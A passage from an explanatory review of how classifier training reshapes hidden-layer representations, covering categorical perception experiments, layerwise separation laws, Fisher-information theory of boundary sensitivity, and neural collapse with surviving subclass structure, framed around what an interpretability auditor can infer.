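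At the lowest values of *k*, separation weakened again but didn't disappear, and compression became even stronger. In these simulations, the whole activation space shrank because the network was suppressing nearly all of its inputs' features.

These simulations cover only one simple kind of category, in which every member shares all the relevant features. An earlier simulation in the same paper used images built from small patches, but the paper contradicts itself about the result. In one passage the effect grows as *k* falls, and in another it grows as *k* rises. The evidence for the direction of this trend therefore comes from the simulations that used lists of features.

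### Digits, cats and dogs

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal looked for the effect by training a network with two hidden layers of 256 units to classify 60,000 handwritten digits. They measured its activations on a series of 16 images that gradually turned a 4 into a 9, two digits that classifiers often confuse. Before training, the activations for neighbouring images were about equally far apart throughout the series. After training, these distances peaked clearly where the network's answer changed from 4 to 9, and the second hidden layer was more categorical than the first.

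One series could be a fluke, so they repeated the test with a three-layer network and the 1,650 digit pairs that passed their selection. They divided each series into 50 images, aligned all the series at the point where the two answers were equally likely, and averaged the distances. The average distance peaked at the boundary in all three hidden layers, and the peak was larger in each successive layer.

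Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal ran a harder test with cats and dogs. They used a convolutional network, whose early layers apply the same small filters at every position in the image, and trained it on 25,000 photographs until it classified about 95 per cent of new ones correctly. A separate image generator, trained on different pictures, then produced two circular series of 28 images each, one of close-ups and one of whole bodies. Each series ran from one dog to a cat, then to a second cat, a second dog, and back to the first dog. It therefore crossed the species boundary twice, and the two same-species stretches served as controls.

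In the last hidden layer, images on opposite sides of the species boundary were clearly distinguishable, but two dogs or two cats were barely distinguishable. The first convolutional layers, where the tongue had caused a peak, had no clear peak between cats and dogs. The last convolutional layers had a clear peak between cat and dog but still distinguished two cats.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also tested a larger network, VGG16, a classifier with 16 layers of weights. They used a version trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and computed their categoricality index from 1,000 pairs of images from the same category and 1,000 pairs from different categories. In a copy with random weights, the index was flat from the first layer to the last. In the trained network, the first layers were barely different from the random copy, the middle layers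 were somewhat more categorical, and the last convolutional layers were much more so. The index was highest in the last two dense layers, where every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

This result alone can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of layer type, because the dense layers of VGG16 are also its last. In a digit network made entirely of dense layers, the index still rose with depth, so layer type isn't the whole explanation. But layer type does seem to matter, because even the first layer of that network had a higher index than the convolutional layers of another network trained on the same digits.

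Dropout could also have made the index rise with depth. This training technique randomly disturbs a layer's activations, and Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal had applied more of it to the deeper layers. When they trained the digit networks without it, the index still rose with depth, but slightly less steeply.

In *Category learning in deep neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) returned to the digits with a more exact measure of how sensitive a layer is to small changes in the input. That measure is hard to compute in deep networks, and they report that the simpler distances from their earlier study are an adequate substitute. They also found that sensitivity generally peaks slightly away from the boundary between two categories, unless the two are equally spread out. These results support the earlier method, but they come from the same researchers and are not an independent replication.

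None of these results directly shows that members of a category moved closer together. A peak at the boundary or a rise in the index could come from larger distances between categories alone. The small networks provide more direct evidence on compression in this strict sense.

### How much each layer contributes

If categorical structure grows with depth, it might build up evenly or appear mainly in the last few layers. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured this with what they call separation fuzziness, which is the collapse ratio without the final division by the number of classes. In many trained image classifiers, they found that each layer reduced it by roughly the same factor:

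D_l ≈ ρˡ · D₀

Here D₀ is the fuzziness of the raw images, D_l is the fuzziness after *l* layers, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The law predicts that the logarithm of the fuzziness falls linearly with the layer number. For networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers trained on small pictures of clothing by three different methods, the correlation between this logarithm and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1.000.

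In one 20-layer network, ρ was 0.818, so each layer removed about 18 per cent of the remaining fuzziness, halving it every three and a half layers. About 13 per cent of the original fuzziness would remain after ten layers and about 2 per cent after nineteen, so the early layers remove most of it.

Adding layers doesn't always improve separation, because ρ can rise with depth. The 20-layer networks ended up with more fuzziness than the 8-layer ones. Of the depths He and Su tried, separation was best with 6 layers for handwritten digits, 10 for clothing images, and 12 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

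The regularity also takes time to develop. In an untrained network, fuzziness may increase from one layer to the next. Early in training, the layers near the input improve fastest, and the later ones then catch up. In a 20-layer network, the straight line began to emerge after about 100 passes through the training data and became clearer over the next 500. An auditor examining an earlier copy of such a network would find that some layers reduced fuzziness more than others.

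He and Su's "law" does not always hold. It did not appear when they left out batch normalisation, a step that puts each unit's activations on a common scale. In residual networks, where blocks of layers add their output to their input, it held from block to block but not from layer to layer. They also found that some networks classify new images well without following it, although further training could restore the pattern without reducing accuracy.

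Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, go further and write that just as many networks don't obey the law. They trained networks with the same layout on handwritten digits but varied the amount of noise and how nonlinear the units were. They increased noise by corrupting the data, disturbing activations with dropout, raising the learning rate or using smaller batches of examples. A standard unit turns every negative total into zero, while a less nonlinear one lets a fraction of it through.

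The layers near the output did most of the separating when the units were strongly nonlinear and there was little noise, while the layers near the input did most of it when the units were milder and there was a lot of noise. The layers contributed about equally only when nonlinearity and noise were balanced, and these networks also tended to be the most accurate on new images. Shi and colleagues obtained the same patterns from a mechanical model in which a chain of blocks joined by springs is pulled from one end. Friction holds back the blocks furthest from the pull, so their springs stretch less, and shaking the chain evens out the stretching. The model reproduces the networks' behaviour closely, but it is an analogy and doesn't derive that behaviour from how individual weights change.

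The two studies also measure separation differently. He and Su's ratio hardly changes if a layer only rotates the space or stretches it along some directions, so they regard nonlinear units as essential to the law. Shi and colleagues divide the total variance within classes by the total variance between them, and a layer can change this ratio by stretching the space along the right directions. This helps explain how *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023), which uses a third measure, could report steady proportional compression within classes even in purely linear networks.

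Steady progress from the first layer onwards seems to conflict with the VGG16 result, where the first layers barely differed from random ones. One likely reason is that fuzziness depends only on the directions in which the class means differ, while the categoricality index depends on distances in all directions. In an early layer, most directions have little to do with the class, so an improvement in a few of them would hardly affect the index. He and Su also used training images, whereas Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used held-out ones, and the law was less exact in some convolutional networks.

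### Where the effect is weak or absent

The effect is strongest in the late layers of a network that has learned a category its inputs didn't make obvious. It depends on the network learning the category, and some of Harnad and colleagues' networks failed to learn it. Failures were most common with the discrete place code and with the place code that had lateral inhibition. With place coding, learning to reproduce the lines can leave them in a more or less random arrangement, in which no flat boundary divides the short ones from the long ones. Some networks needed much more training to get out of such an arrangement, and others never did.

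A recent experiment with people supports the same conclusion. In *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features*, Pérez-Gay, Sicotte and colleagues (2025) asked 96 participants to sort drawings of fish into two invented species, with feedback after each answer. The drawings varied in six features, one to four of which indicated the species, depending on the participant's group. Participants rated how different 80 pairs of fish looked before and after 200 rounds of practice. About 40 per cent learned the categories and, as expected, then rated fish of different species as more different than before and fish of the same species as more alike. The rest had just as much practice and feedback but showed no such change, so exposure alone was not enough to produce it. However, participants weren't randomly assigned to learn the categories or not, so the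 learners may have differed from the others in attention or in some other way from the start.

Pérez-Gay and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the fish, but the result adds little evidence because they used a small set of drawings and deliberately let the network overfit them. They call the result a proof of concept. They also tested only the easiest level, in which four of the six features follow the species, and Thériault and colleagues' simulations suggest that the change should be smallest at that level. These studies are also not independent of one another, since Harnad co-wrote the work on the eight lines, the feature lists and the fish.

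Classes can become easier to separate in deeper layers even when a network is trained without labels. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) tracked a score based on distances within and between classes, and found the usual improvement with depth in networks trained to classify digits and clothing. The score also improved over tens of layers in deep belief networks, which learned the regularities of their inputs layer by layer without digit labels. Handwritten digits already fall into fairly distinct groups, like Thériault and colleagues' categories with many shared features.

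Training can also separate classes that don't differ in any real respect. *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models* (2019) tested how far training increased the separation of classes in each layer and found significant increases by the dense layers in every case. In one case, the classes were samples from the same distribution, so the network could separate them only by memorising which training example belonged to which class. He and Su took their measurements on training images, so they can't rule out this kind of memorisation.

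Nearly all these results come from networks trained to name a category. When He and Su tested BERT, a language model, the even progress from layer to layer did not appear to hold. They suggest that a language model's layers may build up information about single words or word fragments, whereas their measurement required representing each whole sentence as one point.

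## Why does learning categories reshape the space?

A hidden layer usually can't preserve every difference among its inputs equally well, and the training task determines which ones it keeps. In the simulations with lists of features, learning to reproduce the inputs favoured the largest differences, and training with labels then shifted the emphasis to the differences that distinguished the categories. This explains much of the compression in small networks. Explaining why distances peak at a category boundary requires a second argument, about noise and information.

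### Large differences and useful ones

Two old statistical methods show the contrast. Principal component analysis ignores labels and finds the direction in which the data vary most. Fisher's linear discriminant uses the labels and finds the direction that maximises

S = (difference between the two category means)² / (sum of the variances within the two categories)

where the means and variances are those of the points' positions along that direction.

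Suppose every input has a width and a height. Width has the same average in both categories, with a standard deviation of 3 in each. Height averages −1 in category A and +1 in category B, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. Over all the inputs, the variance of width is 9 and that of height is 1.25, so the principal component is width, which carries no information about the category. The discriminant is height, because S is 4/0.5 = 8 for height and 0 for width.

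A layer with a single unit can keep either width or height, but not both. If it keeps width, two inputs are on average 3.4 apart whether or not they belong to the same category. If it keeps height, members of the same category are on average 0.56 apart and members of different categories 2.0 apart. Both distances are smaller than with width, but the ratio of between-category to within-category distance rises from 1 to about 3.5. If the unit also multiplies height by 3, the averages become 1.7 and 6.0, so members of the same category are closer together than with width and members of different categories are farther apart. Fisher's discriminant doesn't determine this multiplier, because S stays the same when the scale changes.

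Thériault and colleagues use the two methods to explain their simulations. They note that an autoencoder with one hidden layer learns a representation equivalent to principal components, and that training on labels produces one "related in spirit" to the discriminant. If the average heights were −4 and +4, height would have a variance of 16.25 and both methods would select it. This case corresponds to the simulations in which most features followed the category and training on labels changed little.

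However, projecting onto a direction scales all distances along it by the same factor, so it can't explain why neighbouring images in the morphed series of digits, cats and dogs ended up further apart at the boundary than elsewhere. This account also predicts no change when the inputs vary along only one dimension, because there is no irrelevant direction to discard.

### From cross-entropy to information

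Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal start their explanation of the peak with cross-entropy loss, the error that most classifiers learn to reduce. For each category *y*, the network outputs a probability g_y(r), which depends on the activations *r* in its last hidden layer. The loss for one example is −ln g_y(r), where *y* is the correct category. It is 0.11 if the network gives the correct category a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives it 0.1.

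The average loss depends on how much the activations reveal about the category. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the category is before anyone looks at the activations. For two equally common categories it is ln 2, or 0.693. The mutual information I(Y;R) is the average amount by which knowing the activations reduces that uncertainty. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's analysis implies that

average cross-entropy = H(Y) − I(Y;R) + decoding cost

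The decoding cost measures how far the network's output probabilities are from the best ones anyone could calculate from its activations. It is never negative.

For example, suppose a layer has one unit, which is on for 90 per cent of the inputs in category A and 10 per cent of those in category B, and off otherwise. The mutual information is then 0.368, and the lowest possible loss is 0.693 − 0.368 = 0.325. The network achieves this loss by giving A a probability of 0.9 when the unit is on and 0.1 when it is off. Overconfident probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would raise the loss to 0.470, of which 0.145 is decoding cost. Better output weights can remove that 0.145, but reducing the loss below 0.325 requires activations that carry more information about the category.

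H(Y) depends on the data, not the network, so minimising the average cross-entropy means maximising I(Y;R) and reducing the decoding cost. Training can't raise I(Y;R) above the information the input carries about the category, and no layer can have more of that information than the layer before it. So when categorical structure increases with depth, the later layers have rearranged the information without adding to it.

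Mutual information alone does not determine the distances between activations, because it stays the same under any reversible rearrangement of them. In a network without noise, two inputs whose activations are a millionth apart are as distinguishable as two whose activations are far apart. Distance matters when there is noise. Activations then vary randomly from one presentation of an input to the next, so nearby inputs can produce the same activations, and the network may confuse them.

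### Two kinds of sensitivity

The theory assumes that a few features of the input contain the information relevant to its category. The simplest case has a single feature *x*, such as an image's position in a series from a 4 to a 9. Two Fisher informations describe what happens when *x* changes slightly. Fisher information is a standard measure of how strongly a probability distribution depends on a number.

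The neural Fisher information measures the sensitivity of the activations:

F_code(x) = −∫ [∂² ln P(r|x)/∂x²] P(r|x) dr

Here P(r|x) is the probability of activations *r* given *x*. If every unit has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to

F_code(x) = Σ f_i′(x)² / σ²

where f_i(x) is the average activation of unit *i* and f_i′ is its slope. This is the squared speed at which the activations move as *x* changes, divided by the variance of the noise. Suppose that changing *x* by 0.1 moves the activations by 0.3, and that σ is 0.5. The speed is 3, and F_code is 9/0.25 = 36. No unbiased estimate of *x* from these activations can have a standard deviation below 1/√36, or about 0.17. F_code also determines how well an ideal observer of the activations could tell two nearby inputs apart, which connects the theory to experiments on human discrimination.

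The categorical Fisher information measures the sensitivity of category membership:

F_cat(x) = Σ_y P′(y|x)² / P(y|x)

P(y|x) is the probability that an input with feature *x* belongs to category *y*, and P′(y|x) is its slope. F_cat depends only on the categories and the choice of feature. It is close to zero well inside a category, where a small change in *x* hardly affects the probabilities, and large near a boundary, where they change quickly.

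For a wide layer, in which many units together make the noise in estimating *x* small, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal derive the approximation

I(Y;R) ≈ I(Y;X) − ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] P(x) dx

where P(x) is how common each value of *x* is. I(Y;X) is the information that the feature itself carries, so the network should first find a feature that distinguishes the categories. The integral is the coding cost, the information lost to noise. Noise does little harm deep inside a category, because the input would belong to the same category even if *x* were slightly different. Near a boundary the same noise can change the answer. The network can reduce this loss by making F_code large where F_cat is large.

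### Why sensitivity needs a limit

The formula implies greater sensitivity at the boundary only if raising sensitivity there lowers it elsewhere. Without that trade-off, the network could keep reducing the coding cost by becoming more sensitive everywhere. For example, multiplying every activation by 10, with the noise unchanged, makes F_code 100 times larger everywhere and the coding cost 100 times smaller.

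An appendix to Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's 2025 paper therefore fixes the average of some increasing function Ψ of F_code. The best F_code then satisfies

F_code² Ψ′(F_code) = F_cat / (2λ)

where the constant λ depends on how tight the limit is. If the limit is on the average of F_code itself, the best F_code is proportional to the square root of F_cat. If it is on the average of ln F_code, the best F_code is proportional to F_cat. The logarithmic limit has a natural meaning, because in a wide layer the average of ln F_code determines how much the activations reveal about *x*. Imposing it amounts to asking the network to keep information about the category while discarding other information about the input, an idea known as the information bottleneck.

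Which rule for setting F_code works better depends on the limit placed on it. Suppose F_cat is 4 for half the inputs and 1 for the other half. If the average F_code must be 10, an equal split gives a loss of 0.125. The square-root rule gives F_code values of 13.3 and 6.7 and a loss of 0.1125. The proportional rule gives 16 and 4 and a loss of 0.125, the same as the equal split. If the limit is instead logarithmic and requires the two values to multiply to 100, the proportional rule gives 20 and 5 and a loss of 0.100, while the square-root rule gives 14.1 and 7.1 and a loss of 0.106.

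The paper's main text states that F_code equals F_cat in the information-theoretic limit, but the appendix derives only that they are proportional. The appendix also considers limits on the ratio F_code/F_cat. These always lead to proportionality, but that adds little support because F_cat is already part of the limit.

Ordinary training doesn't explicitly impose any of these limits. Restrictions on the weights or the range of a unit's activations may have a similar effect, but nobody can determine the corresponding Ψ by inspecting a network. The robust prediction is therefore that F_code rises with F_cat. How steeply it rises depends on the network, and under some unusual limits allowed in the appendix, F_code would jump at some point on the way to the boundary.

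### Two overlapping categories

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's 2021 study includes a case simple enough to work out by hand. The inputs are single numbers drawn from two bell curves, one centred at −0.5 and the other at +0.5, each with a variance of 0.25. If the two categories are equally common, the boundary is at 0 and about 16 per cent of the inputs lie on the wrong side, so no network can classify more than about 84 per cent correctly.

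Let *p* be the probability that an input at *x* belongs to the right-hand category. The logarithm of the odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], is

[(x + 0.5)² − (x − 0.5)²] / (2 × 0.25) = 4x

so p = 1/(1 + e^(−4x)), and its slope is 4p(1 − p). The other category has probability 1 − p and the opposite slope. Adding their contributions gives

F_cat = [4p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = 16p(1 − p)

If the noise is the same everywhere, the distance between the activations of neighbouring inputs is proportional to the square root of F_code. The last two columns below show this distance for the two rules, relative to its value at the boundary.

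| x | p | F_cat | Distance if F_code ∝ F_cat | Distance if F_code ∝ √F_cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (boundary) | 0.50 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (centre of the right-hand category) | 0.88 | 1.68 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

Both rules predict a peak at the boundary, but under the square-root rule it is much gentler.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units on these inputs, adding random noise to the hidden activations. As predicted, the activations of neighbouring inputs were furthest apart at the boundary. To test how precisely the activations encoded each input, they generated 10,000 noisy versions of its activations and, for each version, searched for the input whose noise-free activations were closest to it. These reconstructed inputs varied least at the boundary.

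With several features, F_cat and F_code become matrices, because sensitivity depends on direction as well as position. If there are only two categories, F_cat is zero in all directions except one at each point. On the boundary between the categories, that direction is perpendicular to the boundary. If the categories are bell-shaped and both have the same spread in any given direction, it is the direction of Fisher's discriminant. In the example of widths and heights, F_cat at the boundary is 16 for height and 0 for width. The theory therefore agrees with the simpler account about which direction to keep, and also predicts where along that direction the network should be most sensitive.

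Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal checked this with three overlapping categories in a plane and a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. After training, the network's activations were most sensitive at the category boundaries, and to changes perpendicular to them. Sensitivity to changes along the boundaries shrank relative to sensitivity across them during training, except where all three categories overlapped and both directions mattered. The match between F_code and F_cat was qualitative, so it supports the predicted positions and directions but doesn't show which rule the network followed.

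### When the peak misses the boundary

In the worked example, sensitivity peaks exactly at the boundary because the two bell curves are equally wide. For any two categories and a single feature,

F_cat = p(1 − p) × (slope of the log odds)²

The first factor is largest at the boundary, where *p* is one half. If the bell curves are equally wide, the log odds are a straight line and the second factor is constant. If one curve is wider, the log odds bend and the second factor keeps growing on the wider category's side of the boundary, so the peak moves toward that side.

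Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal illustrate this with categories centred at −1 and +1. When their standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.9, the formulas give a boundary at −0.09 and a peak in stretching at about 0.01. When they are 1 and 2, the boundary is at 0.24 and the peak is at 0.81, where the wider category already has a probability of 72 per cent. The paper describes the shift as typically small, which holds if the categories are fairly concentrated and similar in spread, but in the second case it is considerable. An auditor who took the peak as the boundary would then misplace the boundary.

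### What the theory assumes

The derivation requires categories that overlap, so that some inputs are ambiguous. If no inputs fell between two categories, *p* would be 0 throughout one and 1 throughout the other, F_cat would be zero wherever there were data, and the theory would not predict where the space stretches. Most photographs of cats and dogs are unambiguous, so the theory applies mainly to the few difficult cases and to artificial morphs.

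The theory also assumes that noise is weak compared with the differences the layer represents, and that the layer has many more units than there are relevant features. Dropout adds noise during training, but most networks have no noise when in use. The theory can't be the whole explanation, because categorical structure also increased with depth in the digit networks that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained without dropout. F_code can rise because activations move further apart or because noise falls, so an investigator who measures only distances will miss any rise caused by falling noise.

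Finally, the theory describes a network that has learned optimally from the whole distribution of inputs. Real networks learn from a finite set of examples, can memorise some of them, and stop training before reaching the optimum. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal point out that a network may choose the right category well before its probabilities are accurate. Their simulations used finite training sets and still showed the predicted peaks, which suggests that the qualitative result holds when this assumption fails.

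### Stretching without clusters

A peak in sensitivity at the boundary doesn't mean that the activations form discrete clusters, because clustering also depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary.

With the two bell curves, inputs are most common at the boundary before any stretching, because the curves overlap so much that their sum has a single hump. If F_code is proportional to F_cat, the stretching spreads out the inputs near the boundary and crowds together those further away. The activations then have two humps, but they are still about 52 per cent as dense at the boundary as at the top of either hump. Under the square-root rule, the figure is about 84 per cent. An auditor who looked for empty space between the categories would find none, even though the network had learned them as well as possible.

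Conversely, if the inputs already fall into two well-separated groups, their activations can form two clusters without extra stretching between them. A series of inputs morphed from one group to the other might then show no peak, even though the clusters are obvious.

The theory also allows for differences within a category. In the worked example, F_cat at the centre of a category is still 42 per cent of its value at the boundary, so the best network would keep considerable sensitivity there. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal suggest that this may explain why listeners discriminate sounds within a category better than their naming predicts. Listeners who could draw on earlier stages of processing would retain some of the differences that are lost in the final decision. The theory doesn't imply neural collapse, which is the stronger claim that the activations of a class shrink towards a single point.

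## How far does compression go, and what survives inside a cluster?

Long training can compress a class almost to a single point in the last hidden layer of an image classifier. Most of this compression happens after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training images. Even then, unlabeled differences between images can survive inside the cluster, on a much smaller scale.

### Training past zero error

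A classifier that gets every training image right can still reduce its loss. Raising the probability of the right class from 0.9 to 0.999, for example, cuts the cross-entropy from 0.11 to 0.001. The loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps changing the weights. Papyan and colleagues call this the terminal phase of training. They describe four changes that take place during it, which together make up neural collapse:

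- NC1: The activations of each class shrink towards their class mean.
- NC2: The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and form equal angles with one another, as wide as equal angles can be.
- NC3: The output layer scores each class by multiplying the activations by a list of weights. Each list comes to point in the same direction as the mean of its class.
- NC4: The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest to the activation.

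Mathematicians call the arrangement in NC2 a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short. With three classes, the class means form an equilateral triangle, and with four they form a regular tetrahedron.

Papyan and colleagues trained three types of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They tried ten learning rates on ImageNet and 25 on each of the other datasets, training 480 networks in total. For each of the 21 pairs of network type and dataset, they reported results for the network with the lowest final test error. In these networks, the measures of all four properties moved towards collapse, and continued to do so after the networks had fitted almost every training image.

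The four properties are not independent. Papyan and colleagues prove that NC3 and NC4 follow if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly and the output weights are the best possible for the resulting activations.

### Equal angles say little

The angle in a simplex follows from a short calculation. Take C class means, measure them from the overall mean and scale them to length 1. If they are equally long to begin with, they still add up to zero after scaling. Let every pair have the same cosine *c*. The squared length of their sum is then

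C + C(C − 1)c = 0, so c = −1/(C − 1)

| Classes | Cosine between class means | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° |
| 10 | −0.11 | 96.4° |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.06° |

With many classes, this is close to what random directions would give. In a layer of 2,048 units, a common width for ImageNet networks, the cosine between two random directions averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.022, so a cosine of −0.001 between two class means is well within the range expected by chance.

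The average cosine over all pairs is no more informative, because by the same calculation it is −1/(C − 1) for any set of equally long vectors that add up to zero, however unevenly they are arranged. Only the spread of the cosines can distinguish a simplex from a random arrangement, since it is zero in a simplex and about 0.022 for random directions in the wide layer. Papyan and colleagues also measured this spread and found that it fell towards zero during training.

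Even an exact simplex gives no information about what the classes have in common. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear networks, describes a simplex as a set of vectors at right angles with their mean subtracted. For example, a network could give each of three classes its own unit, so that the class means are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Programmers usually write class labels the same way, as one-hot vectors. Subtracting the average of the three class means from each one produces an equilateral triangle.

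Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, examine this resemblance mathematically for networks trained with squared error. They find that the class means, measured without subtracting the overall mean, change from a simplex to vectors at right angles as the penalty on the output layer's biases increases. Both arrangements resemble the one-hot labels.

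In an exact simplex, the mean for cats is as far from the mean for dogs as from the mean for trucks, so an auditor can't use the distances to tell which classes the network treats as similar. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) extends the collapse measures from ImageNet's 1,000 classes to broader parent categories. If class means within a parent category lie closer together than means from different categories, the network has not reached an exact simplex.

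### Why collapse lowers the loss

To explain collapse, theorists often ignore the image and all but the last layer. They suppose that training could place the last hidden activations anywhere it liked, and ask which placement is best. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, analyse the problem of minimising

average cross-entropy + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

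Here *W* contains the output weights, *b* the output biases and *H* the activations of all training examples. Each ‖·‖² is a sum of squares, and the λs determine how heavily large values are penalized. Ordinary training penalizes large weights in every layer, which is known as weight decay, but doesn't penalize large activations. Zhu and colleagues point out that small weights also keep the activations small. When they trained networks with each kind of penalty, the collapse was similar.

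In the best solution, each class shrinks to a point. Suppose two cat photographs produce activations of 1 and 3 in some unit, and we replace both with 2. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the activations, so the loss at an average is never higher than the average of the losses, and the replacement can't increase the average loss. But it does reduce the penalty on squared activations, because the squares of 1 and 3 average 5, while the square of 2 is 4. The same argument applies to every unit and every class.

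The simplex comes from the same penalty. Any component that all the class means share adds to the penalty without helping to tell the classes apart, so in the best solution the means add up to zero. Moving one pair of means further apart then brings other pairs closer together. Cross-entropy rises faster and faster as classes become harder to distinguish, so the closer pairs would add more to the loss than the distant pair would remove. If all classes are equally common, the best solution therefore has equal angles between the means.

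The proof requires classes of equal size and at least as many units as classes. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with more units than classes, training can't get stuck in a worse local minimum of this simplified problem. This suggests that collapse shouldn't depend on the training method. They trained the same type of network with three quite different methods, all of which produced collapse.

This argument doesn't depend on the images, so collapse shouldn't require the members of a class to have anything in common. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing all the labels in CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, with random ones. Networks that were wide enough memorised the random labels and still collapsed. Because the final arrangement of the classes is predictable, the researchers could also fix the output weights as a simplex before training, and the networks classified new images as well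 as usual.

### Rare classes and new images

Classes in real datasets are rarely equal in size. The average loss counts every example once, so keeping two rare classes apart reduces it less than keeping two common ones apart. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) proves that a simplex is optimal for equal classes and describes a different outcome for unequal ones, called Minority Collapse, which limits how well a network can perform on the rare classes. The prediction came from a simplified model like the one above, and the paper's experiments then confirmed it. The categories an auditor cares about are often rare in the training data, so she shouldn't expect them to be as well separated as the common ones.

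Collapse also occurs mostly on the training set. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) defines two ways it could extend to new images. In strong collapse, the network maps each new image to the mean of its correct class. This condition is too strict, since the definition requires it even of a network trained on ten examples. In weak collapse, the network maps each new image to one of the class points, though perhaps the wrong one.

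Neither happened when they trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The ratio of the variance within classes to the variance of the class means approached zero for training images but levelled off well above zero for test images. Strong collapse did not appear in any of their other combinations of network and dataset either, and in some, even the training images kept a noticeable spread.

When Hui and colleagues increased the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the spread, measured as a ratio, fell for test images but rose for training images. They attribute the rise to stopping training after a finite time, and expect that training indefinitely would remove the spread of training images in every case.

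Galanti and co-authors found that collapse carries over to new images. Hui and colleagues object that a true collapse must result from longer training alone, with the size of the training set fixed. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) also considers collapse on test data too dependent on the data to explain why networks work on new images.

Tight clusters are poor evidence that a network classifies well. Papyan and colleagues are more optimistic about the benefits of collapse, and test accuracy rose in 18 of their 21 networks between the point where the networks had fitted the training set and the end of training. But it fell in the other three, by as much as 2.7 percentage points, and the median change over all 21 was a gain of only 0.35 points. Zhu and colleagues compared three training methods that all produced collapse, and test accuracy still differed notably between them.

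Collapse also varies with depth. In a preliminary experiment on 1,000 handwritten digits, Hui and colleagues tracked collapse in a network with three hidden layers. The last layer collapsed first and most, and the first layer collapsed least.

### Ten classes behind five labels

If a class shrank to a single point, all differences among its members would disappear from that layer. Hui and colleagues illustrate this with ten kinds of image that a network has learned to sort into only two groups, such as animals and objects. Full collapse would leave two points, each standing for five kinds, so a guess at the original kind from the activations would be right at most 20 per cent of the time.

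In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) ran a similar test on real networks. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: aeroplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on only the five merged labels. Its collapse measures followed the pattern Papyan and colleagues had found, and its activations formed five clusters arranged as a simplex. If the collapse had been complete, the best possible accuracy on the original ten classes would have been 50 per cent.

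Yang and colleagues measured the average squared distance between the activations of each pair of original classes. Early in training, the images grouped by their original classes, even though aeroplanes and dogs, for example, shared a label. Classes that shared a label later moved closer together. But two aeroplanes were still closer to each other than an aeroplane was to a dog once there were no training errors left, and this was still true after 1,000 passes through the training data.

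They then tried to recover the ten classes without the original labels. Within each merged class, they reduced the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE and divided them into two groups with k-means. They trained a linear probe to predict the resulting ten groups from the original activations. On new images, the probe identified the ten original classes with more than 93 per cent accuracy, about the same as that of a network of the same type trained on all ten labels from the start.

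This result is stronger evidence than a plot of clusters would be. t-SNE and k-means can both produce misleading groups, but neither would make those groups match aeroplanes and dogs. Yang and colleagues used the true classes to name the groups, trying every possible matching and keeping the best, but this can't account for the score, since random groups would have scored only about 50 per cent. They had a more important advantage in knowing how many classes each label covered, which an auditor would usually have to guess.

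A cluster can keep fine structure even when the collapse measure is near zero, because the two concern different scales. Suppose a layer has a single unit, and one merged class contains two aeroplanes at 0 and 0.002 and two dogs at 0.010 and 0.012. Another merged class with the same spread lies about 10 away. The collapse ratio for the two merged classes is about 0.0000005, which looks like complete collapse. Yet the aeroplanes and dogs have a mean silhouette of 0.80, and a boundary at 0.006 separates them without error. A probe can find that boundary because multiplying all the activations by a thousand would make the gap obvious without changing anything else.

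### When the finer classes disappear

Yang and colleagues found the hidden classes in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, where the two classes in each pair were mixed together even early in training. They have no explanation for the difference. Learning rate and weight decay also affected how clear the finer structure was.

The similarity of the classes also mattered. A network that treats an aeroplane and a dog alike has to disregard obvious differences, so Yang and colleagues also tested classes that resemble each other. They used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 natural families of five, and trained a network on the family labels only. It mixed bicycles with motorcycles but kept both apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. In another family it mixed crabs with lobsters. When they grouped the same 100 classes at random instead, the classes within each group were much better separated.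 They got a similar result with artificial data, where hidden subclasses stayed distinct only if they were different enough.

This seriously limits an audit, because the distinctions that interest an auditor may be more like the one between crabs and lobsters than the one between aeroplanes and dogs. A safety-test prompt and an ordinary prompt on the same subject could differ very little, so failing to find two groups would not show that the network had never distinguished them.

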